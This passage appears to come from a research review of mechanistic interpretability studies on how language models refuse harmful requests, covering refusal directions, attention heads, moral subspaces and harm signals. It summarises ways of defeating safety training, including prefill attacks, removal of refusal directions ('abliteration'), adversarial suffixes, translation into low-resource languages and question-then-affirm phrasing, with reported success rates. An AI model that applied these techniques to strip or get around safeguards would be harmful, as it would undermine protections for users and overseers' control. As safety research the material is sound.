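Other evidence suggests that safety doesn't always depend on a few components. *Attention Is Where You Attack* (2026) reports that removing an attention head identified as critical to safety left the model's safety intact, and that safety depends on how such heads route information. Nguyen and colleagues found that the degree of reliance on a few components varied with the training method and the model. In Llama 3.1 8B, one head had the largest effect after plain imitation, while training on pairs of better and worse replies spread the effect more widely. In Gemma 2 9B, both methods spread it evenly across components. So heavy reliance on a few components seems to be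 a common but not inevitable result of safety training.

### Newer models

The token-level pattern that Qi and colleagues found also appears in a newer model. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, measured a divergence of about 1.8 at the start of Llama 3.1 8B's replies, falling to about 0.5 later. The later figure is still well above zero, and is close to the case in the two-word example where the models split 75 to 25 in opposite directions. But the tokens that the base model still favoured were mostly punctuation and formatting, so much of the remaining difference may have little to do with safety.

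*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) found that starting a model's reply with 25 tokens of a harmful answer reduced refusals from nearly 100% to below 10% in several models, including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 resisted for longer, but refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) found the same weakness across 50 open-weight models, although some reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, were more resistant.

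Zhang and colleagues also examined activations in the open-weight models. Partway through a harmful answer, they inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and recorded the activations at that point. Using these activations, a simple classifier distinguished harmful conversations from harmless ones with more than 99.5% accuracy, and its signal stayed strong up to 2,500 tokens into a reply. Inserting the marker also made many models stop and refuse. Claude Sonnet 4 did so more than 95% of the time, even after 500 tokens of a harmful answer.

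So a model can keep writing a harmful answer while its activations contain the information that the answer is harmful. This is consistent with both the gate reading, on which the marker gives the gate a second chance to operate, and the decision reading, on which it lets an existing judgement affect the reply again. The classifier also worked almost perfectly on a DeepSeek model that was much less likely to refuse, which suggests that the information may not depend much on safety training.

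In reasoning models, the first word no longer reveals whether the model will give a harmful answer. *First Token Matters* (2026) found that words such as "Okay" rise to the top of a model's predictions at the start of its reasoning, whether or not it goes on to give a harmful answer. The refusal signal can also weaken later. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found that it drops sharply just before the final answer, and traced the drop to a small share of attention heads.

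Training can also change the pattern. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains models to reason about safety and reports a large difference from the base model throughout replies to harmful requests. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a conversation before it decides, which moves most of the change into the assessment. *ShallowDefend* still describes current safety training in general as shallow, but it bases this on Qi and colleagues' work, not on a new survey of models.

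### How independent the evidence is

Huang and colleagues chose their attention heads by measuring how much each one contributed along the refusal direction, so their finding that refusal depends on those heads adds little to the finding that it depends on the direction. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) has the same limitation, since it selects heads that align with a shared refusal direction. The neuron study is more independent, because it compared models before and after safety training without using the direction. It supports the claim that safety depends on a small part of the network. The output-layer study supports only the weaker claim that a small part would be enough to produce the behaviour on fairly easy tests.

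The comparisons of opening words support the claim that safety training changes mainly the first few tokens, and they need no access to activations. But they may reflect the same fact as the ablation results. If a chat model carries the result of its decision in one signal at the end of the prompt, erasing that signal will change how the reply begins, and the chat and base models will also differ most at the start of the reply. One mechanism would explain both findings, so they should not count as two separate confirmations of the gate reading.

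Qi and colleagues needed only six training steps to undo safety training, which is separate evidence that it is easy to remove. None of these experiments measures how much information safety training added or shows that refusals are disconnected from what the model has learned about harm. Safety training may change a model's outputs without fully changing its internal representations, but *EvalSafetyGap* treats this only as a hypothesis about particular models and interventions.

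## Does control by one direction mean that the decision is simple?

Even if exactly one direction controls refusal, the decision to refuse may not be simple, because a crude rule and a careful judgement can both end in one signal. People often defend the gate reading by inferring a simple decision from control by one direction, and that inference fails for this reason. Later experiments have also complicated the claim that only one direction controls refusal.

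### One direction or several?

Arditi and colleagues found that the effect of removing the refusal direction varied between models. They tested the edited models on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, with and without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation). Llama 2 7B complied with 79.9% of the requests without a system prompt and 22.6% with its default one, which contains explicit safety guidelines. For the 70B version, compliance fell from 62.9% to 4.4%. The system prompt made much less difference to the Qwen models. So removing one direction did not reliably stop Llama 2 from refusing.

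The 2024 experiments also treated all harmful requests as one group. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues separated 11 kinds of request that models decline. Six concern safety or content policy, such as hate speech and help with crimes. Four have little to do with safety: requests for something the model can't do, questions that treat the model as a person, incomplete requests, and questions with no determinate answer. The eleventh is harmless requests that models refuse by mistake.

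The researchers calculated a direction for each kind of request and compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. In Gemma 2 9B, the similarity was 0.92 between the directions for hate speech and for help with crimes, and 0.13 between those for general safety requests and for incomplete requests. Most pairs fell between these values. When the researchers recalculated a direction from a fresh sample of the same kind of request, the old and new directions typically had a similarity of 0.95 or higher, so sampling noise doesn't explain the differences between kinds.

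Yet adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect. The models refused more harmful requests and more harmless ones, and at high strengths Gemma refused nearly everything. The directions differed mainly in the kind of refusal they produced. For example, one prompt asked how to steal money from an old lady. When steered with the direction for questions that treat the model as a person, the model replied that, as an AI, it was not capable of stealing. When steered with the direction for incomplete requests, it replied that it didn't understand.

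Directions that differ this much can still share the component that controls refusal. Suppose an activation has three numbers, where the first determines whether the model refuses and the other two record the reason. A harmful request changes the activation by (1, 1, 0), and an incomplete one by (1, 0, 1). The cosine similarity of these directions is 0.5, but adding either raises the first number by 1. Joad and colleagues found a similar pattern when they broke the activations down into features. Different kinds of refusal shared many features, and each also had some specific to a reason or style.

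Next, the researchers removed a direction derived from safety requests. They tested Gemma on 47 requests of each kind, all of which it had originally refused. It no longer refused any of the requests for hate speech or help with crimes. But it still refused 34% of the incomplete requests and 45% of each of the other three non-safety kinds. In Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B, refusal rates for the non-safety kinds ranged from 11% to 49%. These rates are harder to interpret, because the researchers had selected test requests that Gemma refused.

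The remaining refusals show that the safety direction doesn't control all refusals. They are only weak evidence against the gate reading, which is about safety training. A model that replies "I can't listen to audio" is stating a limit on its abilities, and a safety gate doesn't have to control that reply.

Removing a direction calculated from a single kind of request never stopped more than about 14% of Gemma's refusals on a test that mixed all the kinds. Joad and colleagues take this as evidence that different refusals depend on different directions. But removing one direction built from a dataset of safety requests stopped 2% of refusals on that test, while removing another built from the same dataset stopped 76%. The two directions differed mainly in which requests the researchers had used to calculate them. Removing a direction may therefore do little because the direction is a poor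 estimate, rather than because the model has a separate mechanism for that kind of refusal.

### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by their effects instead of by averaging activations. They started with a random vector and adjusted it until adding it made the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it made the model answer harmful ones while leaving replies to harmless requests almost unchanged.

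They then looked for whole regions in which every direction had these effects. They describe such a region as a cone, the set of all vectors of the form

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with no λ below zero and at least one above it

The vectors *b* are at right angles to one another, and each λ sets how much of its vector to include. A negative λ could weaken refusal, so the definition excludes it. The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. As the number of dimensions rose, more of the directions in the cone had weak effects, especially in smaller models.

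Directions at right angles can still affect each other. When the researchers removed one, the signal along the other also weakened in later layers, because each layer can mix information from different directions. They therefore defined a stricter condition, representational independence, which requires that removing either direction leave the signal along the other unchanged at every layer. They found several directions that came close to meeting it, although each new one tended to be less effective than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions at once steadily increased the number of harmful answers, and removing four or more produced more harmful answers than removing the original refusal direction.

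This is good evidence that refusal in that model depends on more than one mechanism, but the researchers used the original refusal direction to produce the example replies that guided their search, so the new directions might be different ways of causing the same effect. A search through thousands of dimensions could also find directions that play little part in ordinary refusals. As a check, the researchers wrote adversarial suffixes to weaken the signal along the first independent direction, and these made the model comply 36% of the time. This shows that a prompt can change the signal, though adversarial suffixes are very different from ordinary prompts.

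Other studies report that removing several directions can weaken refusal more than removing one. *SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025) found this in a range of models. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) reports a 65% success rate at eliciting harmful answers from Qwen 2.5 7B after removing the usual averaged direction, and 96% after removing five directions found by another method.

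Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, found that one direction was enough to control refusals of harmful requests in two small models. Adding more directions did not help either to cause refusal or to stop it, although any of several directions worked about equally well. But when the prompt told the model to refuse everything, including a question about nuclear fission and fusion, even five directions did not reliably control the refusals.

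Part of the disagreement may come from how the replies were scored. Wang and colleagues counted any coherent reply that didn't refuse as a success, whereas Wollschläger and colleagues used a judge that rates how harmful the answer is. One direction could be enough to stop refusals, while further directions make the answers more complete.

*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compares ways of removing refusal, nicknamed "abliteration", on older and newer models. Young points out that refusal can have several dimensions in a model's activations even if an edit doesn't need to remove them all. The edits also differ in much more than the number of directions they remove, so comparing how well they work can't settle how a model represents refusal.

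### What more dimensions would change

How refusal directions combine matters more than how many there are. If removing either of two directions stops a model from refusing, refusal depends on both, and adding more directions of this kind makes it more fragile. If the model keeps refusing until both are removed, each direction is a backup for the other, and adding more backups makes refusal more robust.

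Many of the directions in a cone seem to fit the first arrangement, because removing any one of them has a large effect. The independent directions in Gemma 2 2B look more like partial backups, since removing several had a larger effect than removing one. A five-dimensional cone is therefore only a small problem for the gate reading. Five dimensions are few among thousands, and refusal may have more places to break.

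Finding that several directions control refusal wouldn't be strong evidence that the decision is complex. A crude filter could have separate keyword lists for weapons, drugs and hate speech, with each list writing to its own direction. It would use three directions without assessing what the user wants.

The number of directions can even depend on how developers word refusals. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, studied this in OLMo 2 1B, a small open model. When a developer trains a model on an example refusal, the loss on the first token *r* pushes the model's final activation in the direction

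w_r − Wp

The vector w_r is what the output layer compares with the activation to score token *r*, and Wp is the average of these vectors over all tokens, weighted by the model's current probabilities. If every example begins with "I'm", every push contains the same w_r, so the changes tend to concentrate along one direction. They spread out when the openings vary.

Labunets measures this spread by the stable rank, a rough count of the directions that carry most of the variation. For the first tokens in the training examples, the stable rank is 1 divided by the share of the most common token. It equals 1 when all the refusals begin with the same token and 4 when four openings are equally common. In the experiments, when the openings were more varied, the activation changes had a higher stable rank and the refusals were harder to remove using one direction.

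The evidence comes from one small model, and the predicted directions only partly matched the observed ones. But the result suggests that a developer could spread refusal over more directions by varying the wording, without changing which requests the model refuses or why.

### Two models that removal cannot tell apart

Imagine two models that each compute one refusal score and refuse when it exceeds 0.5. The keyword model gives a request a score of 1 if it contains "poison" or "kill", and 0 otherwise. The weighing model estimates three quantities between 0 and 1 and combines them:

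score = harmful intent × severity × (1 − legitimacy of the context)

A vet's question about poison, for example, might have an intent of 0.1, a severity of 0.8 and a legitimacy of 0.9. Its score is 0.1 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.9), or about 0.01.

| Request | Keyword model's score | Weighing model's score |
|---|---|---|
| How can I poison my neighbour's dog? | 1 (refuses) | 0.72 (refuses) |
| What could I put in my neighbour's tea so he never wakes up? | 0 (complies) | 0.90 (refuses) |
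| Which poisons should a vet test for when a dog collapses? | 1 (refuses) | 0.01 (complies) |
| How do I kill a frozen program? | 1 (refuses) | 0 (complies) |

The models disagree on three of the four requests. Setting the score to zero makes both models comply with all four and leaves their ability to answer unchanged. Adding 1 to the score instead makes both refuse all four. By the standard Arditi and colleagues used, the score is necessary and sufficient for refusal in each model.

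The strength of this evidence depends on how likely the result is under each hypothesis:

likelihood ratio = P(removal stops refusal | keyword model) / P(removal stops refusal | weighing model)

The odds after an experiment equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. In the example, removal is certain to work in both models, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

In real models the ratio may not be exactly 1. A complicated judgement might be more likely to affect a reply by several routes, which would make removal less likely to work. Suppose that removal would succeed in 95% of models with a crude rule and 80% of models with a careful judgement. The ratio is then about 1.2, so a successful removal would raise the probability of a crude rule from 50% to only 54%. The question about the neighbour's tea would be far more informative. If a keyword model had a 5% chance of refusing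 it and a weighing model a 90% chance, the ratio would be 18, and a refusal would raise the probability of a weighing model from 50% to about 95%.

A complicated decision could also end in a compact signal because later layers may need only the outcome, not every consideration behind it, to write a refusal. Many chess programs similarly examine huge numbers of positions and summarise how good each one is in a single number. If someone set all those numbers to zero, the program could no longer tell a winning move from a blunder, but this wouldn't show that its analysis had been simple.

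### When one-dimensional control is trivial

Close to a model's output, the architecture guarantees that a single direction controls the choice between any two tokens. The output layer scores each token by multiplying its vector *w* with the final activation *h*, as in the calculation of *r*·*x* for directional ablation. Ignoring any constant terms, the difference between the scores for "I" and "Sure" is

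score("I") − score("Sure") = (w_I − w_Sure)·h

So the choice depends only on how far *h* lies along the direction w_I − w_Sure. Suppose w_I = (2, 1), w_Sure = (1, 3) and h = (3, 1). Then "I" scores 7, "Sure" scores 6, and the direction is (1, −2). Removing the component of *h* along this direction leaves (2.8, 1.4), which gives both tokens a score of 7. Moving *h* a little further the same way gives "Sure" the higher score. Models usually rescale the activation just before this step, which complicates the formula slightly but doesn't change the conclusion.

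The same holds for "Paris" and "London", or any other pair of tokens, however the model arrived at its preference. If researchers had found a refusal direction only in the last layer, they would have learned almost nothing about how the model decides.

The idea that concepts correspond to directions was also familiar before 2024. The original refusal paper describes it as a widely held hypothesis and cites earlier work on truth, sentiment, humour and other concepts. Few people would conclude that a model has a shallow grasp of film reviews just because one direction encodes whether a review is positive. Finding a direction for refusal is no better evidence of shallowness on its own.

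Finding a single direction that controls refusal is less trivial in the middle layers than near the output. The many later layers could have cancelled out a change made there or been unaffected by it. The architecture also doesn't require requests about fraud, weapons and hate speech to share a signal. Arditi and colleagues removed the direction at every layer, including those near the output, so their removal test alone doesn't show what the middle layers do. Their steering test is more informative because they added the direction at only one layer. Later layers turned it into fluent refusals with reasons that fitted the request. For example, when asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B refused on the grounds that some poses could strain the body.

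The effect isn't simply a result of damaging the network either. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* reports that removing up to ten random directions left the refusal rates of Qwen 3 8B and 14B unchanged. Only the smallest model tested, with 1.7 billion parameters, became more compliant, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 22% to 45%.

These results show that many kinds of harmful requests produce a common signal before the reply begins, and that later layers use it. The keyword model and the weighing model could both contain a signal like this.

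### The gate reading without the dimension count

A defender of the gate reading can accept all of this and argue instead that refusal can be cleanly separated from everything else the model does. In this version of the argument, it makes little difference whether refusal has one dimension or five, because a small edit still stops the model from refusing and leaves it capable.

Arditi and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B for a defamatory article claiming that a US president was addicted to heroin. The unedited model refused. With the refusal direction removed, it produced a tabloid headline and invented sources close to the administration, and the published excerpt contains no warning or sign of reluctance. If the model did classify the request as harmful, that classification had no visible effect once the direction was removed. Similarly, cutting a car's only brake line disables its brakes, however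 sophisticated the system that decides when to brake.

Later work has strengthened the case that refusal is separable. Removing the original direction lowered scores on TruthfulQA, which could have meant that refusal was entangled with truthfulness. Wollschläger and colleagues found directions whose removal caused a 40% smaller loss on average. In Gemma 2 2B, the score fell from 55.8 to 47.8 when the original direction was removed, but only to 51.4 when theirs was. At least part of the original loss therefore came from using an imprecise direction.

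Even so, separability bears on only two of the five senses of "superficial": how easy refusal is to undo, and where in the network it sits. The direction that controls refusal shows nothing about how the model decides when to refuse.

### Observations that would tell the readings apart

One useful test is whether refusal has backups. Young notes that in earlier ablation studies, later layers partly compensated for a part that researchers had removed. Joad and colleagues cite a study by Prakash and colleagues that found "hydra" features, which stay inactive until someone suppresses earlier refusal features. If features like these regularly restored refusal, it would not have a single point of failure, which would weaken the separability argument. But backups wouldn't show that the decision was careful, because a keyword filter can also have a backup.

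An experimenter could also test whether the model makes the decision again while it writes, by suppressing the signal only until the reply has begun. Arditi and colleagues removed the direction at every token, which would also block any later decision to stop. With the shorter suppression, the model should continue with the harmful answer if it checks only at the start, but stop once the harm becomes clear if it keeps judging its own reply. The experiments with prewritten harmful openings come close to this test, and most of the models continued. This result favours the gate reading, even though the activations still contained the information that the answer was harmful.

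The most direct approach is to leave the signal intact and change the request, as the question about the neighbour's tea does. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) translated the same harmful requests into many languages. They treat refusal as a threshold on how far a model's activation lies along the refusal direction. In languages such as Hindi and Swahili, a simple classifier could still use the activations to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but the models often complied with the harmful ones. Qwen 2.5 7B complied with 96% of them in Swahili.

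Ifebi and colleagues conclude that the models often represented the harm without raising the refusal signal enough to trigger a refusal. Removing the refusal direction in English could not have shown this, because the model then complies whether or not it has represented the harm. The result gives some support to the gate reading, because if the refusal signal used everything the model represented about a request, it should also have risen in Swahili.

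## What does the model consult when it refuses?

Researchers can test what the refusal signal depends on by translating a request. They have also looked inside models for an assessment of harm and for wider moral knowledge, and tested whether changing these changes refusal.

In OLMo 3, refusal seems to depend partly on harm and little on other moral considerations. In Llama 3.1, it depends on a much broader range of moral content.

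### Harm first, refusal a few tokens later

Software puts each request to a chat model inside a template, which adds a few tokens after the request to mark where the user's message ends and the model's reply should begin. Researchers usually calculate the refusal direction from activations at the last of these tokens. Zhao, Huang and colleagues noticed that refusal depended heavily on these added tokens, so in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* they compared activations at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the template, in chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.

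A model refuses most harmful requests and answers most harmless ones, so most requests can't show whether its activations reflect harm or refusal. The researchers therefore studied harmful requests that a model had answered and harmless ones that it had refused. They checked whether the activations for each of these mistakes were closer to those for correctly refused harmful requests or to those for correctly answered harmless ones.

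At the end of the request, the model's mistakes grouped by whether the request was harmful, but by the end of the template they grouped by whether the model went on to answer. For example, a harmful request that the model answered looked harmful at the end of the request, but a few tokens later it looked like other requests the model would answer.

This order fits the decision reading. But the mistakes show that refusal doesn't simply follow the assessment, because models sometimes refuse requests that their activations had just grouped with harmless ones.

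### Asking the model about harm

The researchers calculated a harmfulness direction the same way as the refusal direction, but from the last token of the request. In Llama 2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Yet adding either one made the models refuse harmless requests, so the harmfulness direction might have been just another trigger for refusal.

To find out, Zhao and colleagues designed a reply-inversion task. The prompt describes a user's request and asks whether fulfilling it could cause harm. The model must answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. Recognising harm normally leads a model to use words of refusal, but in this task it should lead to a word of agreement. They illustrate the results with two requests.

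| What the user wants to make | Answer without steering | After changing the harmfulness signal | After adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cake | No | Certainly (signal raised) | No |
| A bomb | Certainly | No (signal lowered) | No |

Raising the harmfulness signal makes a model refuse an ordinary request for a cake recipe. It also makes the model answer that a cake could cause harm. The best explanation is that the signal changes how the model assesses the request, since simply promoting words of refusal would not produce that answer.

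The evidence about the refusal direction is weaker. The researchers take the unchanged "No" for the cake request as a sign that adding this direction generally does not change the model's judgement of harm. But the bomb example shows that the direction pushes the answer towards "No" even when the request is harmful, which could hide a change in how the model judged the cake request.

### Does answering "No" count as refusing?

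On the forum LessWrong, a commenter called jamies asked whether the "refusal rate" in this task was really the rate of answering "No". If so, the refusal direction had failed to produce a refusal, because "No" is an answer to the question. The commenter suggested that this might undermine the claim that the direction mediates refusal.

Zhao confirmed that the rate counted "No" answers, and explained that the task was meant to set the two directions against each other. The name "refusal direction" mainly describes what the direction does, and Zhao allowed that it may work shallowly, by directly eliciting words of refusal. Zhao also asked whether models represent the idea of declining at all, or only produce the words. When jamies asked what would happen without the forced choice, Zhao expected the model to sometimes decline to answer and sometimes reply with something like "No".

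This reply partly supports the gate reading, because a direction that only promotes certain words need not carry an assessment of the request. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) also gives that reading some support. It breaks the refusal direction down into features for hedging, politeness and apology, none of which detects the content of a request. But the study compared refusals with wrong answers, and it intervened on only one of these features, the one for the standard opening words.

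When Arditi and colleagues induced a model to refuse requests, it gave objections that fit the requests, such as one to yoga. This is hard to explain if wording alone triggers refusal. But the model may have been rationalising, since it had to explain refusals that the researchers had caused.

### What remains when refusal is gone

Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness signal often persists when the model fails to refuse. Some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) greatly weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal strong. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests also had little effect on the harmfulness signal.

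Latent Guard, a detector built on this signal, correctly classified 75% of the prompts that had persuaded Qwen 2 to comply. Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to flag unsafe content, correctly classified 17.8%. On these prompts, Qwen 2's activations reflected the harmfulness of the request more accurately than its replies did.

*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) tested whether a model's activations still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones after its refusal direction is removed. The study covered 12 small Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, including base models, chat models and chat models with the refusal direction removed. It fitted a direction to 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples, then scored each request by how far its activations lay along that direction. It measured success as the probability that a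 randomly chosen harmful request would score higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

As the decision reading predicted, the average score was high (0.982) and removing refusal barely changed it (by no more than 0.003). Some of the harmless requests were chosen because they sound harmful, so the score can't come from alarming words alone.

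This result also fits the gate reading, because the base models did almost as well as the chat models. The ability to recognise harmful requests seems to come largely from pretraining, and safety training may have done little more than connect it to refusal. *harmfulness directions in olmo*, an exploratory forum post, suggests that post-training does somewhat more than that. Harmfulness directions taken from late in pretraining steered the chat model only modestly, while those taken from after post-training worked much better.

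Being able to read harm from a model's activations doesn't show that the model uses that information. There is also no single correct place to look for it. When Llorente-Saguer read the activations of the same requests in two ways, the resulting harm directions were 73 degrees apart, and removing one hardly affected detection with the other. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) instead looks for individual features. It separates features for harm from features for refusal, and several of the refusal features concern caution or a need for approval.

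### What OLMo 3 learned before it learned to refuse

Harm is only one part of morality. Reblitz-Richardson asked whether refusal also draws on the rest of what a model has learned about right and wrong. The main model studied was OLMo 3 7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2, which has released versions of it from throughout training.

To find the model's moral knowledge, Reblitz-Richardson first took three collections of short texts: everyday moral stories, fables, and statements about ordinary conduct. Each moral text had a neutral counterpart. For example, a woman might return extra change that a cashier gave her by mistake in the moral text, and count her change before leaving the shop in the neutral one. Comparing the model's average activations for moral and neutral texts gave one direction per collection. The three directions span a moral subspace, which contains every combination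 of them.

This subspace formed during pretraining. After 1,000 training steps, its cosine similarity to its form at the end of pretraining was already 0.869, and it later reached 0.999. The first stage of post-training rotated the subspace by about 40 degrees, which lowered the similarity to 0.757. Later stages, including reinforcement learning, left the similarity there.

Reblitz-Richardson compared the chat model's refusal direction with the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests in the base model. The cosine similarity was low, at 0.155, but higher than chance would explain, since 95% of comparable random directions scored below 0.070. The similarity didn't grow during the last stage of pretraining. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that post-training built most of the refusal direction, starting from only a weak precursor.

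The paper overstates the contrast by setting this 0.155 against the 0.999 for moral knowledge. The 0.155 compares the base model with the chat model, but the 0.999 compares two stages of pretraining. The base-to-chat figure for moral knowledge is 0.757. The gap is still large, but part of it may come from where Reblitz-Richardson measured the refusal directions, at the end of the chat template. A base model has had no training that would lead it to decide anything at that point. *Base LLMs refuse too* also found that the refusal direction carried over to the base model in two other cases, so OLMo's history may not be typical.

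### Swapping parts of one request into another

Even if post-training built the refusal direction from scratch, refusal could still draw on moral knowledge from pretraining. Reblitz-Richardson tested this with interchange patching, which copies part of the activations from one request into the model's run on another.

The method uses pairs of requests with similar wording but opposite moral standing. One might ask for help embezzling money from an employer, and the other for help managing the employer's money honestly. Copying all the relevant activations from one request to the other changes two signals at the point where the reply begins. One is the refusal signal. The other tracks whether the model is about to approve or disapprove of something when asked for a moral judgement. Reblitz-Richardson then repeated the copying with only *k* directions of moral content and calculated

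R(k) = change in the signal when copying only k moral directions / change when copying everything

A value of 1 would mean that those *k* directions account for the whole effect, and 0 that they account for none. The same calculation works for any part of the activations. In the first 23 pairs, copying everything changed the refusal signal by 0.0833. Copying only the harmfulness direction changed it by 0.0261, or 31% of that. Copying three random directions changed it by 0.0005, or less than 1%.

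With 19 more pairs, making 42 in total, the results were as follows.

| Moral directions copied | Share of the effect on refusal | Share of the effect on moral judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 16 | 0.24 | 0.66 |

As the moral subspace gained directions, it accounted for more of the model's moral judgement, but its share of the effect on refusal levelled off after three directions. The harmfulness direction alone accounted for 0.33 of the effect on refusal, more than all 16 moral directions together. This is possible because much of the harmfulness direction lies outside the moral subspace. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo 3 depends on the perception of harm and does not use most of the moral content that informs the model's judgements.

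Harm accounts for only a third of the effect on refusal, and the experiment doesn't identify the rest. The rest could include finer distinctions between kinds of harm, or differences in topic or wording between the paired requests. Some of it may also be moral. When Reblitz-Richardson removed harm from the moral subspace and copied what was left, the refusal signal still moved by 0.0133, although the experiment couldn't reliably detect an effect that small.

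The contrast between refusal and moral judgement is also uncertain. In a related comparison that used the original moral subspace, the two shares differed by 0.21, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.39. The interval includes zero, so the shares might not differ. Reblitz-Richardson estimates that about 140 pairs would be needed to determine whether they do. Earlier in the network, the shares were closer, at 0.43 for refusal and 0.53 for judgement.

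OLMo 3 may also be a poor guide to models that refuse more consistently. On a five-step scale that ran from ordinary budgeting to money laundering, it refused only about 17% of the most harmful requests, though it refused more on other test sets, up to 62%. The patching experiment measured changes in internal signals, and a change in the refusal signal doesn't always change the reply.

A separate experiment suggests that moral judgement and refusal are not fully independent even in OLMo 3. When Reblitz-Richardson removed the judgement direction, the model refused 74 of 100 harmful requests, up from 62. All 12 changes were from complying to refusing, and removing random directions changed nothing. The judgement direction may influence refusal, or it may lie close to something else that does.

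### Three models that differ from OLMo

Reblitz-Richardson ran some of the same tests on three other chat models, and none of them gave quite the same picture.

| Model | What refusal seems to depend on | Refusals before and after removing the refusal direction | Correct moral judgements before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | Harm | 57.5% → 0% | 75% → 79% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | More than harm, but unclear how much more | 100% → 0% | 87.5% → 81.2% |
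| Llama 3.1 8B | Broad moral content | 90% → 47.5% | 75% → 60.4% |
| gpt-oss 20B | Harm, on correlational evidence | No single direction worked | – |

In Llama 3.1, the moral subspace accounted for 0.85 of the effect on refusal and 0.79 of the effect on moral judgement. Harm alone accounted for 0.59 of the effect on refusal. To check that the broader result wasn't just harm in another form, Reblitz-Richardson measured how much the harmfulness direction overlapped with the moral directions that drove refusal, and found an overlap of 3.6%. Using four harm directions instead of one raised the overlap, but no more than using four directions for positive and negative sentiment did.

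Removing the refusal direction from Llama 3.1 also damaged its moral judgement. It judged 36 of 48 scenarios correctly before the removal and 29 after. Removing random directions had almost no effect on its score. After a half-strength removal, it got four more scenarios wrong but refused as often as before, so becoming compliant didn't cause the damage. Removal can also have non-moral side effects, but this one is evidence that Llama's refusal direction carries moral information. This is hard to explain on the gate reading, because removing a thin layer of control shouldn't affect the model's moral judgement.

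Qwen 2.5 fell between Llama and OLMo. The moral subspace accounted for 0.54 of the effect on refusal and harm alone accounted for 0.38, so Qwen's refusals depend on more than a single harm cue. With only 19 pairs, Reblitz-Richardson couldn't tell whether Qwen's refusals depend on moral content as broadly as its judgements do.

The fourth model, gpt-oss 20B, is a reasoning model. While it reasons, its refusal direction has a cosine similarity of 0.49 with the harm direction and 0.13 with the rest of the moral subspace. Reblitz-Richardson did no patching on this model, so these figures measure how similar the directions are but don't show what causes a refusal.

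Changing the model's reasoning can change whether it refuses, which is the more informative result. When Reblitz-Richardson inserted reasoning that presented a harmless request as dangerous, gpt-oss refused in all seven cases. When the inserted reasoning defended a harmful request, the model complied in six of ten cases, and in five of ten in a repeat test. So whether the model would refuse was not fixed before it began to reason. But the experimenter wrote the arguments, and some were bad, so the result shows that arguments affect the model's refusals, not that the model evaluates arguments well.

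Reblitz-Richardson suggests that refusal is easy to remove when it depends on only a small part of the information the model encodes. OLMo and Llama fit this pattern, but gpt-oss doesn't seem to. Its refusals appear to depend on harm, yet no single direction removed them without making the replies incoherent. The paper treats the link as a correlation across a few models that also differ in size, training and design.

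### When the meaning returns but the refusal doesn't

*Question, Then Affirm* (Xu, Wang and Zhu, November 2026) varied the message instead of the activations. It compared three versions of harmful messages, such as a stereotype about a group of people. The first version stated the claim directly. The second turned it into a question, which no longer endorses the claim. The third added the answer "Yes" to the question, which endorses the claim again.

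If refusal depended on the meaning of the whole message, the model should refuse a direct statement about as often as the matching question with "Yes" added. Across 108 sets of messages, the open-weight model Qwen 3.5 27B refused 29.6% of the direct statements, 8.3% of the questions and 19.4% of the questions with "Yes" added. Adding "Yes" therefore reversed only about half of the drop in refusals between statements and questions.

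The refusal signal changed in a similar way. In another 105 sets, turning the statement into a question lowered the signal in 99, and the affirmation reversed 63% of the drop.

The researchers then examined 13 cases in which the model refused the statement but neither of the other versions. In all 13, the model's output for the affirmed question clearly endorsed the claim, so the model had registered the affirmation. Replacing some of the activations with those from the direct statement restored refusal in 12 of the 13 cases. A narrower change, limited to the effect of turning the statement into a question, restored refusal in 11. When the researchers removed the part of this change along the refusal direction, it restored refusal in only one. The model therefore failed to refuse in these cases largely because its refusal signal had not fully recovered.

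These 13 cases were selected because they showed the mismatch, so they can explain it but not show how common it is. Image generators also blocked affirmed questions less often than direct statements, though outsiders can't tell whether the cause is the same.

The result gives some support to the gate reading, because part of the refusal signal depended on the claim's grammar rather than on what the whole message conveyed. But a filter that detected only direct assertions would not have responded to the "Yes" at all, whereas Qwen's refusal signal recovered more than half of its drop.

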